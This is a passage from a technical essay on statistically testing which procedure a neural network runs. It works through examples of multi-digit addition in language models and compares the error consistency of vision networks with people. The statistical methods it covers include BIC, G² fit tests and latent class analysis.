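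If a claim is about one carry pattern, the investigator doesn't have to treat sums with that pattern as a group, provided their digits are chosen independently. A hundred sums like 246 + 155, in which the units and tens digits both produce a carry, can show how often a network fails on such sums. They provide little evidence about sums like 252 + 163, in which only the tens digits produce a carry, and adding more sums of the first kind doesn't change that.

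### One trained network or a training method

A large set of items can support a precise claim about one trained network, but it cannot show that the same training method would produce the same procedure again. Training starts from random numbers and usually presents examples in random order, so each run produces a different network. The choice of starting numbers, or *seed*, affects the network's answers to many items at once, so its effect doesn't average out over items, as Wang points out.

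*The MultiBERTs* (2021) shows how ignoring one source of variation can lead to overconfidence. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, 25 times with different seeds. One experiment compared two ways of using altered text to reduce gender bias, with 60 occupations as test items. Resampling only the training runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

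Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for planning such studies. With R trained networks, n items and K answers to each item, the variance of the average score on a fixed set of items is

S / R + I / (Rn) + N / (RnK).

Here S is the variance between trained networks, I measures how much the networks differ in which items they find easy, and N is the randomness in repeated answers. More items and repeats reduce only the last two terms. If kappa varied between trained copies with a standard deviation of 0.05, three copies would leave a standard error of 0.029 even with unlimited items. Claims about new items need a further term, which falls only as the number of items increases.

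Reveron-Fonseca trained networks with and without memory to find a red ball in a small maze, using 30 seeds for each type. About ten pairs of networks would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in success, but detecting the same difference in a yes-or-no verdict on whether each network had learned the task would take about a hundred pairs. Randomness in the evaluation caused 76% of the variation in that verdict. Labelling each network as "runs the lookahead rule" or "does not" could waste information in the same way, so it is better to compare the scores themselves.

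The choice of test items can cause more uncertainty than differences between training runs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares vision networks with human brain scans, using five seeds for each training method. Scores varied little between seeds. For one brain region, the choice of images caused much more uncertainty and left the comparison between methods unresolved, so training more networks would not have helped much there.

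Most investigators can't afford to retrain a large language model several times. They can instead test several published models, as Baeumel and colleagues did, but those models differ in data and design as well as in seed. If the models all behave alike, the result is fairly general, but if they don't, the investigator can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

### Testing many candidates

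The more candidates an investigator tests, the more likely it is that a wrong one will pass by luck. If 26 wrong candidates each have a 5% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. The best candidate's score will also be too high. With 160 items and accuracies equal to the network's, the best of 26 unrelated candidates would have a kappa of about 0.16 on average.

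*Holm's correction* limits the chance of even one false positive. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 26 candidates and a 5% limit, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 26, the next below 0.05 / 25, and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the candidates that pass. It suits a first search through a large catalogue of faulty rules, while Holm's correction is better for a final claim about one of them.

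The correction has to count every comparison the investigator made, including variants that did not work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either method to all the comparisons it runs, so the user cannot correct only for those that look interesting. Reveron-Fonseca even counted a planned comparison that was never carried out, and gave no verdict on comparisons added after a look at the early results.

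For 26 candidates, the stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of items needed to detect a given difference in kappa. The increase is much smaller with diagnostic items, on which the candidates predict opposite answers. At a slip rate of 0.1, only about two more of these items are needed to reach a likelihood ratio 26 times as large. Another option is to pick the best candidate on one set of items and test only that candidate on a new set, which needs no correction.

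### Planning by simulation

Formulas cannot easily combine guesses, slips, grouped items and several candidates. A simulation can, because the candidates are already programs:

1. Decide what result would settle the question, such as a likelihood ratio of at least 20 to 1 or an interval no wider than 0.1.
2. Generate a set of items of the planned size and mix, including any groups of near-duplicates.
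3. Let one candidate play the part of the network, with a realistic slip rate, and produce its answers.
4. Run the complete analysis on those answers, with the same bootstrap and corrections as in the real study.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion and how often it reaches a wrong one.
6. Do the same with each of the other candidates in the network's place, and increase the number of items until the results are good enough.

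For example, an investigator might want to choose between full addition with a 10% slip rate and the guessing lookahead rule, using only sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Full addition fails on 10% of these and the lookahead rule on half. The table shows how often the evidence would favor the right candidate by at least 20 to 1.

| Number of sums | Network runs full addition | Network runs the lookahead rule |
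|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66% | 81% |
| 24 | 97% | 97% |

Two dozen of these sums are enough here, though a dozen would be too few. A random sample would need about 240 sums to include two dozen useful ones. The simulation would also show that kappa is the wrong score for this set, because the lookahead rule guesses on every sum.

If there is no detailed model of the network, the copying model of Klein and colleagues can generate pairs of records with any chosen kappa. They copy a fixed number of results, but deciding at random whether to copy each one is safer, because fixing the number can make the simulated interval too narrow. At 50% accuracy, a kappa of 0.5 and 400 items, the interval would be about 0.14 wide instead of 0.17. For comparing the accuracy of two models, *evalci* can simulate shared difficulty by linking their results on some items.

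The slip rate is usually the least certain input. A pilot test on separate items gives a first estimate, but five slips in 50 items are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 3% to 22%, so it is sensible to run the simulation at the high end of that range as well. It is also sensible to fix the number of items before the real test begins, because an investigator who keeps adding items until the p-value drops below 0.05 will too often find a difference when there is none.

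## Choosing a candidate, or rejecting them all

A candidate's *adherence rate*, as psychologists call it, is the share of test items on which its answer matches the network's. Choosing the candidate with the highest rate can be badly misleading, especially when a candidate guesses on some items.

Suppose a network runs the guessing lookahead rule. It then guesses the first digit of *ambiguous sums*, those whose tens digits add up to 9. Full addition matches about half of these guesses, as do the variant that always carries, the variant that never carries, and a second run of the guessing rule. On random sums, each of the four matches about 95% of the network's first digits, so which one matches the most is a matter of chance.

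The adherence rate also doesn't show where the mismatches fall. *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) discusses the recognition heuristic, the rule that if you have heard of only one of two cities, it is the larger. The rule often matches more than 80% of people's choices. But people tend to follow it when it gives the right answer and go against it when it gives the wrong one, so they must know something about the cities besides whether they recognize them.

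### One slip rate for each candidate

Bröder and Schiffer's method replaces the number of matches with a *likelihood*, the probability that a candidate would have produced exactly the observed answers. Each candidate has a constant slip rate, ε, which the investigator estimates from the data. ε applies only to definite predictions; where the candidate guesses between two answers, each has a probability of one half.

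Suppose each item has two possible answers. A candidate makes definite predictions on n items, the network departs from d of these, and the candidate guesses on another g items. Then

likelihood = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ × εᵈ × (½)ᵍ,

which is largest when ε = d / n.

A candidate with more adjustable numbers can fit better simply because it is more flexible, so the comparison includes a penalty. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) is

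BIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + k ln(N),

where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and N is the number of answers. The candidate with the lowest BIC wins.

For example, an investigator gives a network 20 sums like 252 + 163, 20 like 246 + 155 and 20 like 256 + 142, and checks only whether the first digit includes a carry. The network gets 19 right in the first set, 9 in the second and 12 in the third.

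| Candidate | Matches out of 60 | Kappa | Estimated slip rate | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead, guesses | 39 | 0.21 | 5% | 67.5 |
| Lookahead, never carries | 42 | 0.33 | 30% | 77.4 |
| Full addition | 40 | 0 | 33% | 80.5 |
| Coin toss on every sum | 30 | 0 | none | 83.2 |
| Lookahead, always carries | 36 | 0.10 | 40% | 84.9 |
| No-carry rule | 24 | −0.08 | 60% | 84.9 |

*For the candidates that guess, matches and kappa are averages over all possible runs.*

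The guessing rule makes definite predictions only for the 252 + 163 set, where the network departs from it on one of the 20 sums. Its log-likelihood is 19 ln(0.95) + ln(0.05) + 40 ln(0.5) = −31.7. With a penalty of ln(60) = 4.1, its BIC is 67.5.

The variant that never carries has more matches and a higher kappa than the guessing rule, but its BIC is 9.9 points worse. Raising e to half the difference in BIC gives an approximate *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the data favor one candidate over another. Here it is about 140 to 1 in favor of the guessing rule.

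The variant owes its high kappa to luck. It matched 23 of the 40 ambiguous sums, and random guessing would match at least that many about one time in five. Testing more sums of the same three kinds wouldn't help kappa separate the candidates. If the network ran the guessing rule without slips, both candidates would have an expected kappa of 0.25, however many sums it answered. The likelihood does separate them, because a rule with definite predictions and the same slip rate on every sum can't plausibly fail on 17 of the 40 ambiguous sums but only one of the other 20.

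The penalty matters when a candidate is more flexible. Full addition with two slip rates, one for ambiguous sums and one for the rest, fits these answers very slightly better than the guessing rule. But it requires estimating two numbers instead of one, which raises its BIC to 71.5. The data favor the guessing rule by only about 7 to 1, so deciding between the two would take more sums.

The no-carry rule in the last row fits as well as the variant that always carries, but only because a slip rate of 60% allows its predictions to be wrong most of the time. Researchers therefore limit the slip rate. Moshagen and Hilbig drop any strategy that needs a rate of 30% or more, which here would leave only the guessing rule and the coin toss.

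The likelihood can't distinguish between candidates that predict the same answers with the same probabilities. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) extended the method to people's decision times and confidence ratings. The probability that a language model assigns to its answer might serve a similar purpose, if the candidates make predictions about it.

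### A clear winner among the wrong candidates

One candidate always has the lowest BIC, even if all of them are wrong. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated what happens then, using the three strategies for choosing between two options that Bröder and Schiffer had compared: weighted additive, equal weight and take-the-best. For each strategy, they simulated 1,000 people who made 30 choices on each of three item types and erred at random 10% of the time. They also simulated 1,000 people who guessed on every item.

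Another 1,000 people used a strategy that was not on the list of candidates. This *three-cue strategy* goes through the cues one at a time and chooses the first option to have three cues in its favor. The table shows how the method classified each group.

| True strategy | Weighted additive | Equal weight | Take-the-best | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
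| Equal weight | 2.1% | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Take-the-best | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guessing | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Three-cue | 43.2% | 0% | 41.8% | 15.0% |

When the true strategy was on the list, the method was almost always right. When people used the three-cue strategy, which was not on the list, the method assigned 85% of them to a strategy that none of them used. In more than 99% of these data sets, the Bayes factor between the best and second-best strategies was still above 3, a common threshold for positive evidence.

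The design of the items explains the near-even split. On two of the item types, the three-cue strategy, weighted additive and take-the-best all make the same prediction. On the remaining type, weighted additive and take-the-best predict opposite choices, while the three-cue strategy guesses. The winner was therefore whichever of those two the 30 guesses happened to favor. Even a 16 to 14 split gives a Bayes factor of about 11 if the person made six errors on the other items.

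Even the 15% of people left unclassified are not evidence in the method's favor. Thirty coin tosses split 15 to 15 about 14.4% of the time, so most of these cases were probably ties. Without ties, the method would have misclassified nearly everyone in this group.

### Testing whether the departures are even

As a remedy, Moshagen and Hilbig propose checking each candidate's *absolute fit*, meaning whether it could plausibly have produced the data, before comparing it with the others. If a candidate is right and the network's errors in following it are random, the network should depart from the candidate's definite predictions equally often on every item type. Departures that cluster in some types are *systematic errors*, and they count against the candidate even if they are few overall.

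The test compares the observed number of matches and departures in each item type with the number expected from the candidate's single slip rate:

G² = 2 × sum of [observed × ln(observed / expected)].

G² is 0 if the fit is perfect and grows as the departures become more uneven. With three item types and one slip rate, a correct candidate's G² should exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

In the example with 60 sums, full addition has a slip rate of one third, so the network should depart from it between six and seven times in each set. It actually departs once, 11 times and 8 times in the three sets. The resulting G² of 14.0 rules out full addition with a constant slip rate. The variant that never carries also fails the test, with a G² of 10.9, but the guessing rule passes easily, with a G² of 1.0.

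When Moshagen and Hilbig added this test to their simulation, it excluded 95.5% of the people who used the three-cue strategy. It also left unclassified a much smaller share of the people whose true strategy was on the list: 7.6% of those who used weighted additive, 5.7% for equal weight and 10.3% for take-the-best.

A 5% test should reject about 5% of correct cases. The higher rates probably arise because the 5.99 threshold is only approximate when each item type has about three slips. Moshagen and Hilbig suggest finding the threshold by simulation if counts are small. The investigator generates many data sets from the fitted candidate, computes G² for each, and counts how often G² is at least as large as the observed value.

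### Two language models that fit neither candidate

The published results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on the five carry sets show why this check is necessary. Each set has 100 sums, which is enough to compare the guessing lookahead rule with full addition at a constant slip rate.

| | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 200 ambiguous sums | 52 | 33 |
| Errors on the 300 other sums | 0 | 2 |
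| Better candidate | Lookahead rule | Full addition |
| Evidence for the better candidate | 2 trillion to 1 | 22 billion to 1 |
| G² for the lookahead rule | 49 | 101 |
| G² for full addition | 105 | 53 |

*With five sets and one slip rate, G² should stay below 9.49.*

Both candidates fail the absolute test for both models by a wide margin. Mistral is closer to the lookahead rule and Gemma to full addition, though the two models' errors follow much the same pattern. An investigator who looked only at the relative evidence would still conclude with great confidence that the models use different procedures.

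Full addition with two slip rates, one for ambiguous sums and one for the others, passes for both models. Its G² is 0.9 for Mistral and 2.5 for Gemma, against a threshold of 7.81. This is a reasonable candidate, but it doesn't explain why ambiguous sums are harder. It also came from looking at these results, so it still needs a test on new sums.

A candidate may fit poorly because a secondary assumption is wrong, even if its central idea is right, as Moshagen and Hilbig note. Here the first assumption to doubt is the constant slip rate, because a network could use full addition and slip more often where a carry is hard to judge. Moshagen and Hilbig suggest measuring how hard a strategy is to carry out by teaching it to people and counting their mistakes. An investigator could similarly train a network on a candidate's answers and see where it slips, although a different network might slip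 elsewhere.

If slips are more common on some items than on others, the candidate has to include a rule for how the slip rate varies, and that rule must have few adjustable parameters. With a separate slip rate for every item type, full addition would fit any set of first digits in the 60-sum example perfectly, so the test could never reject it.

A very large test can reject a candidate that might be right in every respect that matters. With 10,000 sums of each of two types, slip rates of 5% and 6% would give a G² of about 9.6, well above the rejection threshold of 3.84 for two types. Moshagen and Hilbig recommend requiring stronger evidence for rejection when there is a lot of data, so that the risk of rejecting a correct candidate equals the risk of keeping a wrong one. To do that, the investigator must first decide how large a difference would matter.

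### When a network mixes procedures

All the candidates may also fail because the network uses more than one procedure. It might use full addition on some sums and the no-carry rule on others. Its overall error rate could then be close to that of full addition with occasional dropped carries, but its wrong answers would differ.

The sum 256 + 167 = 423 can distinguish the two candidates. If the network switches to the no-carry rule 10% of the time, its only wrong answer is 313, which lacks both carries. If it instead drops each carry independently with a probability of 10%, it answers 413 and 323 about 9% of the time each, and 313 only 1% of the time. A few dozen errors on such sums would be more than enough to tell the candidates apart.

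Other mixtures produce the same pattern of errors as a single algorithm. A network that picks between always carrying and never carrying with equal probability on each ambiguous sum gives each answer as often as the guessing rule does. Mistral got 74% of the ambiguous sums right. A network would do equally well if it used the units digits on 48% of these sums and guessed on the rest, or if it always used them but misjudged the carry 26% of the time. Telling these apart requires some feature of the sums that predicts when the network switches.

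Pooling several networks can also create a mixture of algorithms. Suppose 20 trained copies of a network include ten that always carry on ambiguous sums and ten that never do. Together they get 50% of sums like 246 + 155 right and 50% of sums like 256 + 142, exactly as if all 20 were guessing. But individually, every copy gets one kind right and the other wrong. If the copies were guessing, about half would get both sums right or both wrong on any pair containing one of each kind.

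### Latent class analysis

*Latent class analysis* searches for such groups without knowing in advance who belongs to which. It assumes that the respondents fall into a small number of hidden classes. Each class has its own probability of a correct answer on each item, and within a class the answers to different items are independent. The probability of a given record is therefore

sum over classes of [share of respondents in the class × product of the class's probabilities for each result].

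For the 20 copies, the analysis would find two classes of equal size, one always right on sums like 246 + 155 and the other always right on sums like 256 + 142. A program fits models with one class, two classes and so on, and selects the number of classes using measures of fit. The investigator then compares each class's pattern of answers with the candidates' predictions. The method needs records from many respondents, so it suits a set of trained copies better than a single network.

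Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, applied latent class analysis to Siegler's balance-scale rules. Siegler had assigned a child to a rule if enough of the child's answers matched it, but the cutoff was arbitrary. Latent class analysis replaces the cutoff with a statistical test. Jansen and van der Maas found classes that followed rules in the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Some of these rules differed from Siegler's, and no class used the correct rule. The rules of pupils between stages were hard to identify.

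Jansen and van der Maas also analyzed answers from a neural network that the psychologist James McClelland built in 1989 to simulate how children learn the task. McClelland and a colleague had argued that the network acquires rules in sudden steps, as children seem to. According to *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007), such claims about networks rested on Siegler's scoring method. The latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe its behavior.

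This result does more than reject one candidate, because the analysis could have found rules that nobody had proposed. But it doesn't show what the network does instead. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009), an extended version of the network learns through small changes in its connections, which gradually make it more sensitive to distance. Such a network can appear to follow a rule for much of its training without ever having a fixed set of answers.

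Cascade-correlation networks, which add units as they learn, gave a different result. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) found that latent class analysis could sort these networks' answers into rules. Some were rules that children use, including Rule I, Rule II and the addition rule, but others had never appeared in people. An investigator who tested only the known human rules could have missed the new ones or assigned them to the nearest human rule.

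*Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (Shultz and Takane, 2007) objected that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, and that the unfamiliar rules might be such classes. *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, by van der Maas and colleagues, replied that the problem was less severe, and that Siegler's scoring is similar to a very restricted form of latent class analysis. An investigator can avoid much of this dispute by checking whether a small class reappears in a new set of trained networks.

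More basically, Schapiro and McClelland doubt that children fall into separate classes, as the method assumes. Researchers also have to restrict the model to keep the number of estimated quantities manageable, and different restrictions can lead to different classes. When Schapiro and McClelland reanalyzed one set of children's answers with other restrictions, the results changed.

It is fairer to compare a model that has classes with one that doesn't. *The balance-scale task revisited*, by Hofman and colleagues, tests a rule-based class model alongside one in which children weigh the number of blocks against distance in a graded way. For addition, the graded model could be noisy full addition, and the classes could be the three versions of the lookahead rule.

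### Many small heuristics

A network may also have no complete procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do simple arithmetic. They focused on Llama-3-8B, which outputs a three-digit answer as a single token. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

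The researchers first replaced internal values with values from another problem and measured how much the answer changed. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons (single internal units) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, on 226 − 68, one neuron makes results between 150 and 180 more likely, and others respond when the first number is even. An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

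To check that the heuristics mattered, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applied, and fell less on other problems. Switching off several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

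A bag of heuristics should tend to produce wrong answers that satisfy most of the heuristics. Suppose one group of neurons favors answers to 147 + 255 that end in 2, and another favors answers between 380 and 410. Only 382, 392 and 402 satisfy both, so the choice among them depends on other neurons. If those neurons favor 402 too weakly, the network may answer 392, which is also the no-carry rule's answer.

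A sum without carries can distinguish these explanations. On 231 + 124 = 355, the same failure could produce 345, but dropping carries could not, because this sum has none. Errors from a bag of heuristics may also depend on features that a carry procedure ignores, such as whether the first number is even or whether the answer falls near the edge of a range. The investigator can check for this by comparing error rates among sums with the same carry pattern. Detecting a difference between 8% and 12% would take about 880 sums of each kind, and more if the investigator tests many features.

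The relevant features may be hard to guess. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems with too few heuristics, but the problems it got wrong had more heuristics on average than those it got right. The heuristics' total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. If failures depend on the sum of many small effects, they may look random to anyone who sees only the answers.

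If the network's answers vary, repeating the same items can help distinguish random slips from failures that depend on the particular numbers. Suppose half the sums in a carry pattern fail 20% of the time and the other half never fail. With one answer per sum, this looks the same as a constant slip rate of 10%. With two independent answers per sum, both are wrong on 2% of the sums, compared with 1% under a constant slip rate. Repeating items doesn't help if the network always gives the same answer to a sum.

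Errors can therefore rule out a specific noisy algorithm, such as full addition that drops carries at a constant rate, but not every noisy algorithm. If the slip rate can differ for every sum and every wrong answer, full addition can reproduce any error profile, including that of a bag of heuristics. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to intervene in the network, as Nikankin and colleagues did, and check whether damaging a group of neurons causes errors on the sums that group's heuristic covers.

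They may also have missed some types of heuristic, because they defined the types by looking for patterns that people would recognize. They warn that models that handle numbers one digit at a time might work differently, so their results are a weak guide to Mistral and Gemma, which write the first digit of a sum before the rest.

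## What happened when vision networks were compared with people

Since 2020, researchers have used error consistency mostly to compare vision networks with people. Later studies have changed how several of the early results should be interpreted.

### Sixteen networks and ten people

In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to the much deeper ResNet-152. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as cat or car. Ten people each saw 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers had data from only two people for ordinary photographs.

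They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections like those in the brain. It had the best results so far on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the primate visual system. The table gives average kappas on the cue-conflict images.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
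| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, and its errors were no more like people's. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest kappa of any two networks, 0.793, although one has 121 layers and the other 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and convolutional networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks all use fairly similar ones.

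The kappas in the table are hard to compare because the accuracies differ so much. If the shape counts as the right answer, people were right 77.5% of the time, and ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were right 18% of the time. At those accuracies, ResNet-50's average kappa with people could not exceed about 0.12, whereas its kappa with CORnet-S could have reached 1. The observed 0.068 therefore still reflects some overlap, since people were right on roughly 90% of the images that ResNet-50 got right and 75% of the others.

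The conclusion about strategies is still right for these networks, but the answers themselves are better evidence for it than kappa is. Cue-conflict images are diagnostic items because a system that goes by shape and one that goes by texture will give different answers. People nearly always chose the shape, while ResNet-50 usually chose the texture. When it chose one of the two, it chose the shape 21% of the time. A network trained on images with altered textures chose the shape 81% of the time, and its kappa with people was higher, at 0.195. Part of the increase in kappa is probably due to accuracy, since choosing the shape more often also makes a network right more often.

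Networks that did better on ImageNet agreed more with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. On those, AlexNet agreed with people as much as networks several years newer did.

### What larger training sets changed

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with people, using 85,120 answers from 90 participants. Of the 17 image sets, five contained sketches, silhouettes and other altered pictures. The other twelve contained photographs, and each had one kind of distortion, such as blur, noise or low contrast, usually at several strengths. The networks differed in architecture, training objective and amount of training data.

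The amount of training data had the clearest effect. Networks trained on far more images than ImageNet contains were more accurate on the distorted images and had higher error consistency with people. Transformers had slightly higher error consistency than convolutional networks. A regression on data, architecture and training objective explained about half of the variation in error consistency between networks. A post on Machine Learning for Science (2022) concluded that large datasets seemed much more effective than learning strategies inspired by biology.

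The network closest to people was CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and their captions. One possible reason was that ImageNet's labels contain mistakes and CLIP had learned from better ones. To test this, the researchers relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was hardly more accurate or more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50, so better labels were probably not the reason.

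They also checked why networks agree so much with one another. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same images. ResNet-50's kappa with a second ResNet-50, trained on images with altered textures, was only 0.10. Training data therefore seems to affect the errors more than design does, although the second ResNet-50 was probably much more accurate on line drawings, which would also lower kappa. On silhouettes, the two kappas were almost the same, 0.71 and 0.67.

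Even the best networks in the study agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

### Which differences survive a second look

The 2021 study ranked the 52 networks without confidence intervals for their scores. Klein and colleagues added them in 2025 by bootstrapping the whole calculation. The gap between people and networks held up, but most differences between networks with similar scores did not. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

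They also ranked the networks again in each of 10,000 resamples and compared each new ranking with the original using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.88, which means that 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% switched (0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88). Klein and colleagues misread this as 88% of pairs keeping their order. The 52 networks form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs switch order in a typical resample. The broad order is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact rank of any one network is not.

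The intervals show that the gap between people and networks doesn't depend on which images the researchers happened to use, but not how much of the gap comes from differences in accuracy. As Klein and colleagues point out, accuracies differed more between networks and people than between one person and another, which limits kappa. They considered leaving out the conditions with the largest differences, but these vary from network to network, so the networks would no longer have been compared on the same images. The intervals also don't seem to account for the choice of participants, since the method resamples answers rather than people. Each set of images had only four to ten participants.

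Brain-Score uses the same human data for one of its measures. It doesn't keep the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with their copying model and guessed each network's accuracy. A version of CLIP came first in the ranking by errors, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. Earlier results for CORnet-S had shown that a high rank on Brain-Score need not mean human-like errors.

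### Comparing graded decisions

A network that has to choose between "cat" and "dog" first computes a score for the image and then gives an answer depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. Error consistency uses only the final answer. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared the scores instead. Their method has four steps:

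1. Take two categories and record each system's internal activity for every image. For a monkey this is the firing of neurons, and for a network it is usually the last layer before the output.
2. Find the direction in that activity that best separates the two categories. An image's position along it is its *decision variable*.
3. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across the images within each category. The correlation is high if the same cats look dog-like to both systems.
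4. Repeat this for all pairs of categories, correct for noise in the recordings and take the average.

The images showed objects from eight categories, 400 from each. The recordings came from about 100 neurons in each of two macaques.

| Comparison | Decision-variable correlation |
|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet, with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or richer datasets, with the monkeys | 0.24 |

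Networks resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other, which confirms the main result of the earlier studies in a different way. But other results differed from those studies. Networks trained on more data were no closer to the monkeys, and more accurate networks were further from them. Networks also did not resemble one another much more than the two monkeys resembled each other. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed kappa from the same recordings: 0.22 for the two monkeys, 0.23 for pairs of networks and 0.13 for networks with monkeys.

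Qian and colleagues argue that the very high kappas between networks in the 2020 study came partly from biased thresholds. The networks had learned to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of related categories to get answers for the 16 broad ones. Qian and colleagues say this made the networks choose some categories far too often. When they trained a separate classifier on each network's internal activity for the line drawings, the networks became more accurate and agreed less with one another.

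A shared bias can raise kappa even when two systems have nothing else in common. Suppose two systems classify equal numbers of cats and dogs, and both are biased toward the label "dog". Each classifies 95% of the dogs and 45% of the cats correctly, and within each category their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.30. With neutral thresholds, each would classify about 78% of both animals correctly (if the scores are normally distributed), and kappa would be zero. The decision-variable correlation is zero in both cases.

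Whether such a bias should count depends on the question. Removing it made sense in the 2020 study, where it was a side effect of the averaging. But a threshold can also be part of a network's procedure. If two networks estimate the carry in the same way but one rounds up when unsure and the other rounds down, they will give different answers to many sums. Comparing their answers would reveal this difference, but a decision-variable correlation would not.

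The effect of larger datasets is harder to determine. Qian and colleagues suggest that networks trained on them scored higher in 2021 because their accuracy on distorted images was closer to that of people. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different images, and one tested people while the other tested monkeys.

The monkey results also have limits. Most of them come from two animals, although the link between higher accuracy and lower similarity also appeared in a third monkey from another dataset. The monkeys looked at the images without classifying them, so their "decisions" come from a classifier that the researchers fitted. The raw pixels of the images had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, which makes the networks' 0.29 look less impressive.

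The same idea could help with addition. When a language model is about to write the first digit of 147 + 255, it gives some probability to 3 and some to 4. The ratio of these probabilities is a graded decision. Among sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the ratio should shift towards a carry as the units digits get larger if the model runs noisy full addition, but not if it runs the lookahead rule. This test would work even if the model always wrote the correct digit, in which case error consistency would be useless.

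### Results from 2026

Three studies from 2026 reuse human answers from the earlier experiments, so they add evidence about networks but not about people.

Blurring images brings many networks' behavior closer to people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) starts with Imagen, a network that generates pictures but can also classify them. Imagen had reached a kappa of 0.31 with people on the 2021 images, the highest so far, and other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images makes a network's vision more like a person's. But Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

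Wolff and colleagues did the same to images before showing them to a large CLIP network that does not generate anything.

| System | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

So the loss of detail is enough to explain Imagen's lead without appealing to how it learned. The researchers think blurring works because people can't see much fine detail in an image shown for only 200 milliseconds. If so, part of the earlier gap between networks and people came from differences in their input rather than in how they processed it.

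Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy to exactly the human level, which could raise kappa by itself. This probably explains only a small part of the effect, because accuracies of 78% and 72% still allow a kappa as high as 0.84, although the accuracy difference may have been larger for some types of image. Wolff and colleagues also used a program to search for the filter that maximized kappa, and it found one that removed fine detail. If only lower accuracy mattered, there would be no reason to expect that kind of filter. They fit and tested the filter on the same images, so its kappa of 0.38 may be slightly too high.

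They calculated that the highest possible kappa on these images is 0.674, well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another. A system that always gives the most common human answer can exceed the human score, just as a candidate algorithm's agreement with a network can exceed the network's agreement with itself. The human score is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit.

Which networks make the most human-like errors depends on how difficult the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped the conditions of the 2021 study by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They scored each network by its average agreement with people on which images are hard and on which wrong answers to give, relative to the agreement among people. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks came closer to people than transformers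 trained only on images did. On very difficult images, those transformers came closer, and the kappas of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under strong blur or noise. Networks trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of difficulty, but no network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

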